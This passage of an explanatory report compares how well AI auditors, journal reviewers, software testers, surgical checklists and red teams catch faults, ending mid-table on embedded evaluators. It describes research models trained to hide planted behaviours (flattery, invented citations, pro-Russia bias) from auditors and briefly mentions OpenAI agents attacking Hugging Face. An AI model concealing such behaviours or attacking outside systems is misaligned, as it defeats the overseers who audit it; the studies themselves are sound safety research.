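Contests between people are hard to repeat, because auditors who have learned the answer cannot take part again. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI investigator, which they could run thousands of times. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, such as always flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in four ways, which gave 56 models, and trained every model not to disclose the planted behaviour.

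The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. Each run went as follows:

1. The investigator questioned the target model, sometimes with the help of an extra tool, until it had written 25,000 tokens.
2. It listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.
3. Another AI model checked the guesses against the truth. If any of the ten was right, the run counted as a success.

Each overall success rate is based on 896 runs, 16 on each of the 56 models. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second AI model to write many varied text openings and returned the target's continuations in bulk.

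Both figures overstate sensitivity, because the investigator knew there was something to find and only one of its ten guesses had to be right. If a reviewer gave signers ten suspicions, of which at most one was true, the signers would still have to do most of the work of finding out which, if any, was correct. A more capable investigator might raise the figures, though, and Sheshadri and colleagues think further work on the tools would help.

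The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. They trained half the models on documents that described the behaviour and the other half on conversations that demonstrated it. They also trained the models not to confess, using a milder or a stronger form of training. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models with the documents and the milder training, but in only 22.2% on models with the conversations and the stronger training. The best tool reached 86.6% on the easier group. On the harder group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most did worse than chat. The best tool has a model continue a piece of text, which is close to how a model learns from documents, so part of its success probably reflects the planting method. Nobody knows which group is more like a model that picked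 up a bad behaviour by accident.

Success also depended on the kind of behaviour. With ordinary chat, the investigator found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with users' mistakes in only 17. When it could also read transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool, it found the second behaviour in 41 runs but the first in only 37, and its overall success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%. Investigators that read Petri's summaries asked the target about a third as many questions as those with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas that Petri had suggested. In another case, the summaries directly described a model that grew more and more excited as a conversation went on, but investigators mistook this for flattery, much as the human team had drawn the wrong conclusion from its probes.

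One behaviour resembles a rare harm, because a random sample of ordinary conversations would seldom have included a user who triggered it. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic, and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this. A tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation did much better, because the model invented users who worked at Anthropic and the investigator followed up the clue. On the models with the milder training against confession, the tool succeeded in 15 of 16 runs for one version and 14 of 16 for the other.

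### What happens when there is nothing to find

All 56 AuditBench models have a planted behaviour, so the success rates cannot show how often the investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested this with an AI auditor that could conclude that a model had no hidden behaviour. When the auditor examined the ordinary Llama model, which had no planted behaviour, it correctly found none in only 8% of attempts with a prompt that asked a direct question, and in 49% and 53% with two other prompts. Its typical false alarm was a vague aim of keeping users engaged, which one could suspect in almost any chatbot.

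At that false alarm rate, a flag would be nearly useless if hidden faults are uncommon. Suppose 5 models in 100 have one, and an auditor flags 58% of the faulty models and half of the sound ones. The auditor would flag about 3 faulty models and 47 or 48 sound ones, so a flag would raise the chance of a fault only from 5% to about 6%. The two rates come from different auditors and tasks, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why sensitivity should be reported with a false alarm rate.

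The best result by human auditors has the same gap. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a 2025 contest, run by Marks and colleagues, in which three of four human teams discovered the objective that researchers had hidden in a model. That is encouraging, but the contest did not include sound models built to mislead the teams, unlike the later one by Taylor and colleagues. The two contests also set different tasks, so comparing three teams out of four with one model out of five shows little about whether auditors are getting better or worse.

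### Journal reviewers and planted errors

Journals have tested their reviewers on a much larger scale. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analysed a trial with 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The researchers took three published papers about randomised trials, disguised them, and put nine major and five minor errors of method into each. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%.

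Reviewers caught biased randomisation more often than any other error. This flaw in how a trial assigns people to treatments undermines the purpose of a randomised trial. Just over 60% of reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not.

*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), an earlier report on the same trial, shows that reviewers can miss most of the faults and still reach the right verdict. Untrained reviewers found an average of only 2.13 of the nine major errors in the second paper, yet 76% of them recommended rejection, which the researchers considered the right answer. The missed errors do no harm if the journal rejects the paper, but an AI developer who repairs the reported faults and then releases the system would release it with the unreported ones.

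The low sensitivity may partly reflect the design. Some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough faults to reject a paper. Reviewers also knew the papers were part of a study, which may have made some careless and others more careful. Two other features suggest that sensitivity is even lower in practice. Fewer than half of the 1,256 reviewers the researchers assessed took part, and those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who stayed.

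Training produced a small, temporary improvement. On the next paper, reviewers who had attended a full-day workshop found an average of 2.96 major errors and those who had studied a training package at home found 3.14, compared with 2.13 for untrained reviewers. About six months later, the averages were 3.18 for the workshop group, 3.37 for the home-study group and 2.71 for the untrained group, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment. Just over 80% of those who took the training had expected their reviews to improve.

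Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a 2023 review of ten trials, found that trained reviewers spotted 3.25 errors out of nine and untrained ones 2.7. This result comes from a single trial with 418 reviewers, and the figures closely match those for the third *BMJ* paper, so it is probably the same evidence rather than independent confirmation. Even at face value, the result means that training raises the share of errors caught only from 30% to 36%.

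The 30% figure is a poor estimate of what red teams find, because a red team can keep questioning a model, while journal reviewers work from a written account and cannot rerun the trial. The figure is more relevant to people who judge the argument in a safety report, since they too depend on what its writers chose to include.

### Reading programs and running them

Software engineers have compared reading with testing directly. Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, gave short programs to 42 students and 32 professionals from NASA and a contractor, Computer Sciences Corporation. The study also appeared as a journal article in 1987. Four programs of between 145 and 365 lines contained 34 faults in total. Each person examined three of the programs and used a different method on each:

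- In code reading, they worked out from the text of the program what it did and compared this with its specification, without running it.
- In functional testing, they chose inputs on the basis of the specification, ran the program and looked for wrong results.
- In structural testing, they read the program and chose inputs that would make every statement run at least once.

On average, people found 50% of the faults. The professionals found 5.09 faults per program by code reading, 4.47 by functional testing and 3.25 by structural testing. They also found faults faster by code reading. Most of them had expected functional testing to work best. Among the students, reading was no better than functional testing in one group, and the three methods did equally well in the other. Basili and Selby also cite an experiment in which reading was no better than testing, and another in which it was worse.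 We can reasonably conclude that careful reading can compete with testing on small programs, but not that it is always better.

The professionals thought they had found 75% of the faults, but they had found 50%. Code readers judged their own performance most accurately, with a correlation of 0.79 between their estimates and their results. Functional testers' estimates had no relation to their results. A manager who approved a program because the testers felt they had been thorough would have had almost no evidence that they had been.

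Basili and Selby recorded every input the testers used, so they could see at which stage faults were missed. The tests made an average of 68% of the faults visible in the program's output, and the testers noticed about 70% of the visible ones. Multiplying the two gives 48%, close to the share of all faults that the testers found. For AI, this suggests that generating more test conversations will help less than expected unless whoever reads the replies can recognise a bad one.

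The tests ran 97% of the programs' statements on average, but testers with higher coverage did not find more faults. Structural testing, which derives its inputs from the existing code, was particularly weak at finding missing features. Of the people who used it, 44% found none of the faults of omission.

### How far reviewers agree

In Basili and Selby's experiment, some people found every fault in a program and others found none, and years of professional experience explained little of the difference (a correlation of 0.22). The *BMJ* figures suggest that two reviewers would often disagree even about biased randomisation, the error that reviewers found most often. If 60% of the reviewers who reject a paper notice this error, two of them picked at random will both notice it 36% of the time, both miss it 16% of the time, and differ the remaining 48% of the time.

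The people who scored the *BMJ* reviews agreed with one another much more closely. Two researchers independently counted the major errors each review identified, and their counts had an agreement score of 0.91, where 1 is perfect. The two editors who rated each review's overall quality agreed less, with a score of 0.65. Counting the planted faults a review catches is therefore a fairly objective way to judge it, and more objective than asking experts to rate its quality.

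Little evidence shows that training makes reviewers agree more. Cochrane found two small trials with grant reviewers. A video course raised agreement by 0.14 points in a trial with 75 reviewers, and individual feedback raised it by 0.18 points in one with 41, but both results were compatible with no effect. The AI audit contest over hidden ability had only one blue team, so it could not measure agreement.

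Disagreement among reviewers is useful when they pool their findings, because each may catch what the others missed. Combining different methods can help in the same way. In Basili and Selby's experiment, code reading was best at finding faults in how parts of a program fit together, and functional testing was best at finding faults in the order of its steps. But when a single person signs off and reviewers tend to disagree, the decision depends heavily on who that person is.

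### Are planted faults easier to find than natural ones?

A few studies allow a comparison with natural faults. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which journal reviewers identified only a fifth of the natural reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials, compared with 30% of planted errors at the *BMJ*. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, the usual review process correctly judged an average of 5.03 of nine aspects of reporting per paper across 119 manuscripts, while random guessing would average 4.5. These results suggest that natural faults are at least as hard to find as planted ones, but a gap in reporting is a different sort of fault from a bad method, and reviewers may care less about it.

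The software experiment suggests no clear difference in how often reviewers find planted and original faults. The professionals found about 75% of the faults in one program and 28% in another, though both contained only faults that their original programmers had made. They found 47% in a third program, which had a mixture of original and planted faults. The kind of program evidently mattered more than where its faults came from.

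Planted faults in AI models could be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that their narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, which may make a planted behaviour easier to find than one that emerged more diffusely. But they also trained their models to keep the behaviour secret, and a natural fault may come with no such training. The contest over hidden ability went further, with a red team that designed the faults and chose the tests to defeat the evaluators. Its results are more relevant to a malicious developer than to an honest one whose model has an accidental flaw.

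Some planted faults may rarely appear in a model's behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its supposed behaviour in more than half of its replies to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model, Qwen3-14B. Missing a behaviour that seldom appears is not the same failure as missing an obvious fault, so a benchmark with many weak behaviours would make auditors look worse than they are. The Llama models behind AuditBench's main results all showed their behaviours more strongly than Llama did without the added training, though some showed them much more often than others.

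None of these experiments planted a harm that takes months to appear. The closest were AuditBench behaviours that build up over a conversation, such as growing steadily more excited, but an auditor can see those in minutes. Planting such a slow harm would mean exposing people to it for months, which would be hard to justify.

For other faults, developers could borrow a method from Basili and Selby's experiment, in which one program contained real mistakes recorded during its development and later put back. An AI developer could do the same with faults that had reached users, giving the faulty version and some sound versions to reviewers who had never heard of the incident. The faults would be natural, and the developer would still know what they were. But the test would include only faults that somebody had noticed, so it could not measure how well reviewers find the ones that everybody has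 missed.

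## Studies of whether checklists work, in AI and in surgery

Experiments with planted faults measure what reviewers find, but a deployment checklist is meant to change what happens to users. A direct test would compare the harm from releases that went through a checklist with the harm from releases that did not. Researchers have done something close to this in surgery, counting deaths and complications. In studies of AI checklists, researchers mostly count what people write on the form or ask whether they found it easy to use.

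### What studies of AI checklists have counted

In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) examined 37 publications about 27 tools, including checklists, documentation templates, workshop guides and software for detecting unfairness. They distinguish usability (how easily people can use a tool) from effectiveness (whether using it causes the intended change). Most of the evaluations tested usability. Only four publications directly discussed effectiveness, and two of those relied on a classroom exercise and a series of pilot workshops.

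Many evaluations gave one person a tool and a public dataset, which leaves out most of what happens in a company. Berman and colleagues point out that an employee may find a template easy to fill in during a test and then fail to persuade a manager that it is worth the time. They collected the tools in late 2022, chose them for variety, and looked only at public documents, so companies may have better unpublished evidence. We know of no later study that measures a checklist's effect on released AI systems, though one may exist.

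Two smaller studies come closest. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) tested three impact assessment forms on 38 students in an 80-minute class. An impact assessment is a structured set of questions about how a planned system could affect people, much like a long deployment checklist. The forms came from the US government's CIO Council, Canada's Treasury Board and Microsoft. Students worked in teams of three or four, playing a machine-learning scientist, a product manager and users' representatives. Each team filled in one form for an imaginary video chatbot, either for general use or for interviewing job applicants. Before and after filling in the form, each student listed the three issues the developers most needed to address.

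The forms influenced what students worried about. Five students who used Microsoft's form named stereotyping as a new top concern, and nobody who used the other forms did. Several who used the US form, the only one that had a question about people under 18, became concerned about children. Half of the students changed their minds about which value, such as fairness or safety, was most urgent.

The differences between forms are fairly good evidence that an item on a form draws attention to the harm it mentions, and they suggest that a harm missing from the form will get less. No team discussed its product without a form, so other changes could have come from the hour of discussion rather than from the form. The products did not exist, so nobody could check whether the students had listed the right harms.

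Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, had 29 practitioners fill in two parts of Microsoft's impact assessment for their own projects. To recruit people with little interest in responsible AI (RAI), the researchers advertised a study about evaluating machine-learning models and screened out applicants who seemed very interested in RAI. Participants completed the first part with only the form. For the second, they also read short AI-written stories about how their own system might hurt someone. Some participants got plain stories and others got vivid ones, designed to be surprising and severe. In one vivid story, a maintenance program keeps postponing repairs to a lift because hardly anyone uses it, until the lift traps the disabled employee who depends on it.

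With only the form, participants listed an average of about 1.4 harms, and six of the 29 left the section blank. The stories made a large difference if they were vivid:

| | Plain stories | Vivid stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent, form alone | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes spent, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed, form alone | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed, with stories | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm added | 0.31 | 1.38 |

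Nobody checked the listed harms against real ones, so the longer lists could mean that participants caught more real harms, raised more false alarms, or both. One participant called a vivid story "hypothetically possible, but very implausible". Two months later the researchers wrote to 25 of the participants, and nine replied. The six who had read vivid stories described changes to their work, such as stricter checks on data, while the three who had read plain ones described little or no action. These self-reports from a small group that chose to answer are encouraging about motivation, but they do not show that any user was safer.

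### Two surgical studies that disagree

The most famous evidence for checklists is *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009), a World Health Organization (WHO) study that introduced a 19-item list at eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania. Surgical teams go through the list aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. They check, for example, who the patient is, where to operate, whether the patient has had antibiotics in the past hour, and whether the count of needles and sponges is complete.

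Hospitals around the world took up the surgical safety checklist after deaths fell by almost half in an earlier study. Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) used this opportunity to compare operations in the three months before and after each hospital introduced a checklist, and found no significant reduction in deaths or complications.

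| | WHO study | Ontario study |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Operations before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Operations after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |
| Source of complication data | Data sheets from trained collectors and surgical teams | Administrative records |

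The two results on deaths are less contradictory than they look. Ontario's result is compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, which rules out a halving of deaths there but not a modest benefit. In the WHO hospitals in rich countries, the fairest comparison, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The results for complications are harder to reconcile. Complication rates fell from 10.3% to 7.1% at the WHO study's hospitals in rich countries but barely changed in Ontario. The difference may arise partly because administrative records miss many complications, as Urbach and colleagues acknowledge. Most of the Ontario patients also went home the same day, and about a fifth of the operations were on eyes, so there was less harm to prevent.

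### Separating the checklist from everything else that changed

Both studies compared results from before and after the checklist, so the difference also includes the effect of anything else that changed in the meantime. Haynes and colleagues kept their study to less than a year because surgery was unlikely to improve so much on its own in that time. This is a reasonable defence against slow trends, but it does not exclude the Hawthorne effect, people's tendency to do better when they know someone is studying them. Results were similar with and without an observer in the operating room, but the teams without one filled in the data sheets themselves, so they knew about the study too.

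Results from individual hospitals show how hard it is to tell what caused the improvement. Haynes and colleagues recorded six safety steps, including timely antibiotics and a sponge count. At one hospital, the share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 30% to 96%, and infections of the surgical wound fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The antibiotics are a plausible cause of the drop in infections. At another hospital, teams took all six steps for 94% of patients both before and after adopting the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The team briefings, which were new to that hospital, may have helped, or the cause may have been unrelated to the checklist.

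Longer records can show whether results were already improving before a checklist was introduced. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (Qaiser, Noman and colleagues, 2024) describes a later study of Auckland City Hospital, one of the eight in the WHO study. After the checklist was introduced, patients spent an average of one more day alive and out of hospital during the 90 days after surgery. But patients' results had been improving since 2004, several years before the checklist, and kept improving until 2013. In a simple before-and-after comparison, some of that trend would look like an effect of the checklist.

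Scotland provides better evidence that a checklist can save lives. A 2019 cohort study by Ramsay and colleagues, summarised by Qaiser and colleagues, linked the checklist to a 36.6% relative fall in deaths among surgical patients. Mortality fell by 0.003 percentage points a year before hospitals introduced the checklist, 0.069 points a year while they were introducing it, and 0.019 points a year afterwards. Patients who did not have surgery showed no such pattern. An existing trend or a general improvement in Scottish hospitals therefore cannot explain the result, but another change that affected only surgery at the same time could.

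Lacassie, Ferdinand and colleagues (2016), in *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation*, compared 29,250 pairs of similar patients at a hospital in Chile and found 27% lower odds of death after the checklist was introduced. One patient in each pair had surgery before September 2009 and the other had it later, so even with matching, other improvements at the hospital could explain some or all of the difference. Wound infections, which the checklist's antibiotic item should reduce, did not fall significantly.

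A stepped-wedge design deals with timing more directly. Departments adopt the change one after another, and those still waiting show what happens without it. Storesund, Haugen and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical Efficacy of Combined Surgical Patient Safety System*, used this design in three departments of a Norwegian hospital that already used the WHO list. The departments added further checklists for the periods before and after surgery. Complications rose from 14.7% of operations to 16.5%, but the later group included more emergencies and far more brain and spine surgery. After adjusting for such differences and for time, the researchers found that the odds of a complication had fallen by 27%, with a plausible range of 2% to 46%. They found no effect on deaths. The order of departments was not random, so this is still weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

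Qaiser and colleagues count 12 of 13 studies in which deaths fell after hospitals adopted the WHO checklist. This count treats a tiny, uncertain fall the same as a large one, and several of the studies have the weaknesses of before-and-after comparisons. The Scottish and Norwegian results are stronger evidence because they account for trends. The evidence suggests that a surgical checklist probably prevents some harm, but that hospitals should not expect deaths to halve.

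### Ticking the box and doing the check

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. In The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, is sceptical of such figures. Some supporters of the checklist, including one who had helped hospitals across Canada introduce it, also objected to the Ontario study's methods in an article from Longwoods, a healthcare publisher. They had a stake in the result, but the WHO study gives good reason to distrust figures like Ontario's. It recorded individual steps, and patients received all six in only 56.7% of operations after the checklist was introduced, up from 34.2% before.

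Fidelity, the degree to which people carry out a procedure as intended, was low in the Norwegian study. Staff completed all five new preoperative checklists in only 5.6% of operations. The researchers had picked departments with committed managers and a good record with the WHO checklist, and they sent regular reports on compliance, so ordinary workplaces would probably do worse.

Comparing operations with complete and incomplete checklists can give a misleading measure of how much completing the list helps. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital that fully completed the list in 39% of operations. Compared with the period before the checklist, the odds of death were 77% lower for patients with a complete list and 57% higher for patients with none. The missing checklist cannot explain the higher odds, because patients in the earlier period had no checklist either. More likely, staff skipped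 the form when a patient was already in grave danger, which makes complete checklists look more effective than they are.

People can also believe in a checklist without carrying it out properly. In *Surgical checklists*, O'Connor, Reddin and colleagues (2013) surveyed 107 surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses at an Irish hospital where audits had found that staff generally used the checklist. In all three groups, the most common response to the idea that it reduces human error was "strongly agree". The most common response to the statement that everyone stops and listens during the check was "strongly disagree". Anaesthetists complained that the check often came when they were busy with the patient's airway. Many staff also saw needing several signatures as an obstacle. O'Connor and colleagues warn that a carelessly applied checklist can create a false sense of security.

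AI teams also treat review as a box-ticking exercise, much as surgical staff describe. Before their experiment, Nahar and colleagues spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation with an active governance team, which provided templates, training and coaching. One data scientist skipped the template's sections on fairness and validation. One team filled in its templates after the work was over, solely to show clients that it had complied. Another data scientist, when the researchers asked about possible concerns, immediately replied that the project had none. The researchers observed only one organisation and could not record the meetings.

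The wording of a form can make box-ticking easier. One of Johnson and Heidari's students noticed that many questions on the Canadian form asked whether the organisation had a procedure for dealing with a problem, without specifying its contents, so a team with a useless procedure could truthfully answer yes. A better item would require something a reviewer can inspect, such as the date and result of the procedure's last test. People who sign off on a release could also pick a few ticked items at random and ask to see the underlying work, since the completed form alone gives them roughly the information that Ontario's ministry had.

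### Prompting known actions and discovering unknown faults

Surgical checklists have an advantage that many AI checklists lack, because most of their items prompt an action that doctors already know to be useful. Haynes and colleagues cite earlier research in which well-timed antibiotics reduced wound infections by 33% to 88%. The share of patients who received them correctly rose from 56% to 83% in the WHO study. If b is the reduction in risk for a patient who gets the antibiotics, and patients are otherwise alike, infections should fall by this proportion:

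expected fall = b × (0.83 − 0.56) ÷ (1 − 0.56 × b)

This gives an expected fall in infections of between 11% and 47%. Infections fell by 45%, from 6.2% to 3.4%. Antibiotics alone could explain that only if their benefit was near the top of the range, so other things probably helped. The calculation is possible because researchers had measured the benefit of antibiotics separately from the checklist.

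Surgical checklists seem to do little about dangers they leave out. *The Creation of a Pediatric Surgical Checklist for Adult Providers* reports that the WHO list affects deaths and wound infections, which it targets, but not deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot, usually in the leg), which it does not target. In Ontario, recorded cases of thrombosis rose from 0.03% of operations to 0.07%. The numbers are small and the rise may be due to better recording, but there is no sign of a wider benefit. Similarly, Johnson and Heidari's students picked up the particular concerns that their forms mentioned.

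An AI checklist usually mixes items that prompt a specific task with items that require the team to identify the problems itself. Microsoft's questions about beating the baseline and monitoring drift prompt the team to run a comparison and set up monitoring. Surgical evidence gives some reason to expect items like these to help, provided that the team does the work and the work is useful. Microsoft also asks whether the team has taken any ethical concerns into account. To answer well, the team must first find those concerns, and nothing in the surgical studies suggests that being asked will reveal them. A student who used Microsoft's impact assessment likewise wrote that its quality "depends heavily on the reliability and creativity" of whoever fills it in.

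The designers of the extra checklists in the Norwegian study started from known risk factors and checked their items against records of actual adverse events. An AI developer could likewise add an item after each incident, such as a test for the fault that caused it. This should reduce repeat failures, but it would not protect against a rare harm that has not happened yet or a slow harm that nobody has connected to the system.

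A checklist can also require a search for faults, for example by blocking release until an outside red team has spent 200 hours attacking the system. This requirement makes the search more likely to happen, but the share of faults found still depends on the red team.

AI developers could test their checklists much as the Norwegian hospital did, by introducing them to one product team at a time, ideally in random order. The main obstacle is that such a study needs many releases. Storesund and colleagues calculated that they needed 3,641 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%. Failures that affect a whole release may be more common than deaths in surgery, which would reduce the number needed. If 20% of releases had a serious failure and a checklist cut this to 10%, the usual formula gives about 200 releases in each group for the same chance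 of detecting the difference. That would be feasible for a large company with hundreds of small models, but not for a laboratory that releases a few major models a year.

Such a study would also need a longer follow-up than the one by Haynes and colleagues, who followed patients only until they left hospital, for up to 30 days. That is long enough to catch many surgical complications, but not slow harms. Where counting harms is impractical, developers could at least count how often teams carry out the known steps, as Haynes and colleagues did for six steps. If a checklist doesn't change how often teams carry them out, it is unlikely to make users safer.

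## Interviews and surveys on how review is done

Even when a rule requires a red team to attack every system before release, what the team finds depends on what it may examine, how long it has, and whether anyone acts on its report. Researchers have studied these conditions by comparing published red-teaming exercises and interviewing red-teamers.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 98% of respondents agreed that laboratories should commission outside red teams before deploying powerful models. This suggests broad support for red teaming in the field, but support could be just as high if red teams missed most faults.

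### What red teams have to work with

Feffer and colleagues compared six exercises that companies or organisers had described publicly. The targets were Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and a range of models at the hacker convention DEF CON. Two ran for six or seven months before release. In others, crowdworkers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, and visitors to a live event could do only one task.

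Access to the model also differed. Most human testers could only send it messages and read its replies, though some experts also got a version without its safeguards. When developers used one language model to attack another, they usually needed full access to its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

One exercise specifically investigated risks to national security, but most looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. Organisers hoped that a broad aim would make testers try many different things, but testers who were short of time sometimes kept returning to whatever topic gave harmful answers most easily. This happened in the exercise that produced the largest public collection of attacks, with 38,961 entries, so the number of attacks is a poor guide to how many different things the testers tried.

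Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of the harmful behaviour, and none had its full cost disclosed. Developers often left out how they had fixed the problems, which made it hard to tell whether the fixes were adequate. All six found problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model. This is weaker evidence of lax sign-off than it looks, because a developer that cancels a model has little reason to publish a report on it. The exercises are also several years old, and Google's limited release of Gemini 4 Argon shows that a developer can now restrict a model over safety concerns.

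Feffer and colleagues also sorted 104 research papers by the kind of risk they studied. Of these, 69 studied a risk whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and only 19 were solely about risks that nearly everyone recognises, such as leaking private data. This affects how sensitivity is measured, because reviewers who disagree about what counts as a fault will also disagree about how many faults a red team missed.

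### The dispute over "security theater"

Security theatre means measures that make people feel safe without making them much safer. Feffer and colleagues argue that red teaming verges on security theatre when companies or officials present it as the answer to every risk. Each exercise covers a limited set of faults, so a team that looks for abusive language may never test whether the model helps with phishing. Red teaming also has no agreed definition or reporting standard, so it can become what the paper calls an "approval-stamping process", in which a developer announces that it red-teamed a model without disclosing what the testers attacked, what they found or what changed as a result.

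The same paper also defends red teaming, on the grounds that companies may use it effectively in private and that all six exercises revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. Engineers can use a list of faults to make repairs, but the public cannot learn from it how many faults remain.

Feffer and colleagues propose questions for organisers to answer before, during and after a red-teaming exercise, such as which version of the model the team will attack, how much time it has, and who is responsible for repairs. Publishing the answers would at least let outsiders see what nobody had tested. The paper also describes a problem that the questions would not solve. Employees may have too much at stake to recommend blocking a release, while outsiders who would recommend it usually lack the power to block it.

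### Where findings get lost inside organisations

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or worked closely with those who did. The interviewees included company employees, contractors, university researchers and a product manager, and more than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming. Eleven described red teaming that began only after the software had been built, and four described it as starting just before release.

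Interviewees described faults that were not found, not reported or not acted on. Some organisations limited what testers looked for before testing began. One tester at a social media company worked in a team of four that checked whether a comment-writing program used forbidden words. Each member had a separate part of the word list, and they discussed nothing beyond it. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot worked from a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms. Both tests would have missed a harmful reply that contained none of the listed terms.

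Familiarity also narrowed the search in other ways. A university researcher said that red teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults where those colleagues have already added defences. In another organisation, a manager told testers to skip attacks that had been described online, assuming the engineers had already fixed them. The red team could usefully have tested whether they had.

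Pressure also affected what testers could report. On the fifth day of one exercise, a contractor's boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. The two sides were often unequal. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and in another organisation the whole red team was four part-time interns.

The clearest case of testers reporting a fault that nobody acted on involved weather-prediction software. The testers got into the system through a back door and paused the sensors that supplied data to its AI. The flaw was in the system's basic design, and the defenders could not repair it. Leaders were furious and ordered the testers to stop attacking.

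Rules from outside did not always help. An engineer at an online shopping company explained that regulators were unlikely to single out a firm for violations common in its industry, so the company would "aim to be the second least" compliant with safety rules. Other organisations took findings more seriously. One developing a therapy chatbot arranged for human counsellors to support test users who showed signs of distress.

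Ren and colleagues recommend starting red teaming earlier, when changes cost less. This is plausible, because late discoveries mean expensive rework and delays, but the study did not compare early and late red teams. The researchers recruited a small sample from one country through social networks and referrals, and the interviews mostly give the testers' side. Managers might have had good reasons for some of the decisions that testers resented. Nobody counted how many findings each organisation received or ignored, so the interviews show how findings get lost but not what percentage.

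### Outside assessors before autumn 2026

Outside evaluators do not answer to the product manager, but they have usually had less access, information and time than internal reviewers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes how these limits often affect external evaluations. *Structured Access for Third Party Research*, which draws on interviews with AI researchers, found that some had dropped whole lines of research because they could not get access to suitable models.

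Lack of time can prevent an assessment altogether. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes Anthropic's account of why Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive AI, did not formally assess Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most such evaluations.

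Evaluators have also needed permission to publish. When METR (2026) assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received a version of the model without safeguards and could read the model's unedited reasoning. But OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the results.

More time with a finished model would not solve every problem because, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out, some dangers arise while a company is still training a model or using it internally. One example is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo argues that tests on the final version could not have caught this problem because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo promotes itself as a potential embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its point about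 timing is sound.

### Assessors inside the companies

Two companies have since let assessors work on their premises. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that staff from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". The stated aim was to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. OpenAI announced its agreements with four organisations a month later.

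The details of Anthropic's terms here come mainly from *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report that quotes the company's announcement. OpenAI's terms vary by assessor. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe some of them, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further details from OpenAI and Apollo.

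| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks, with staff whom OpenAI must approve |
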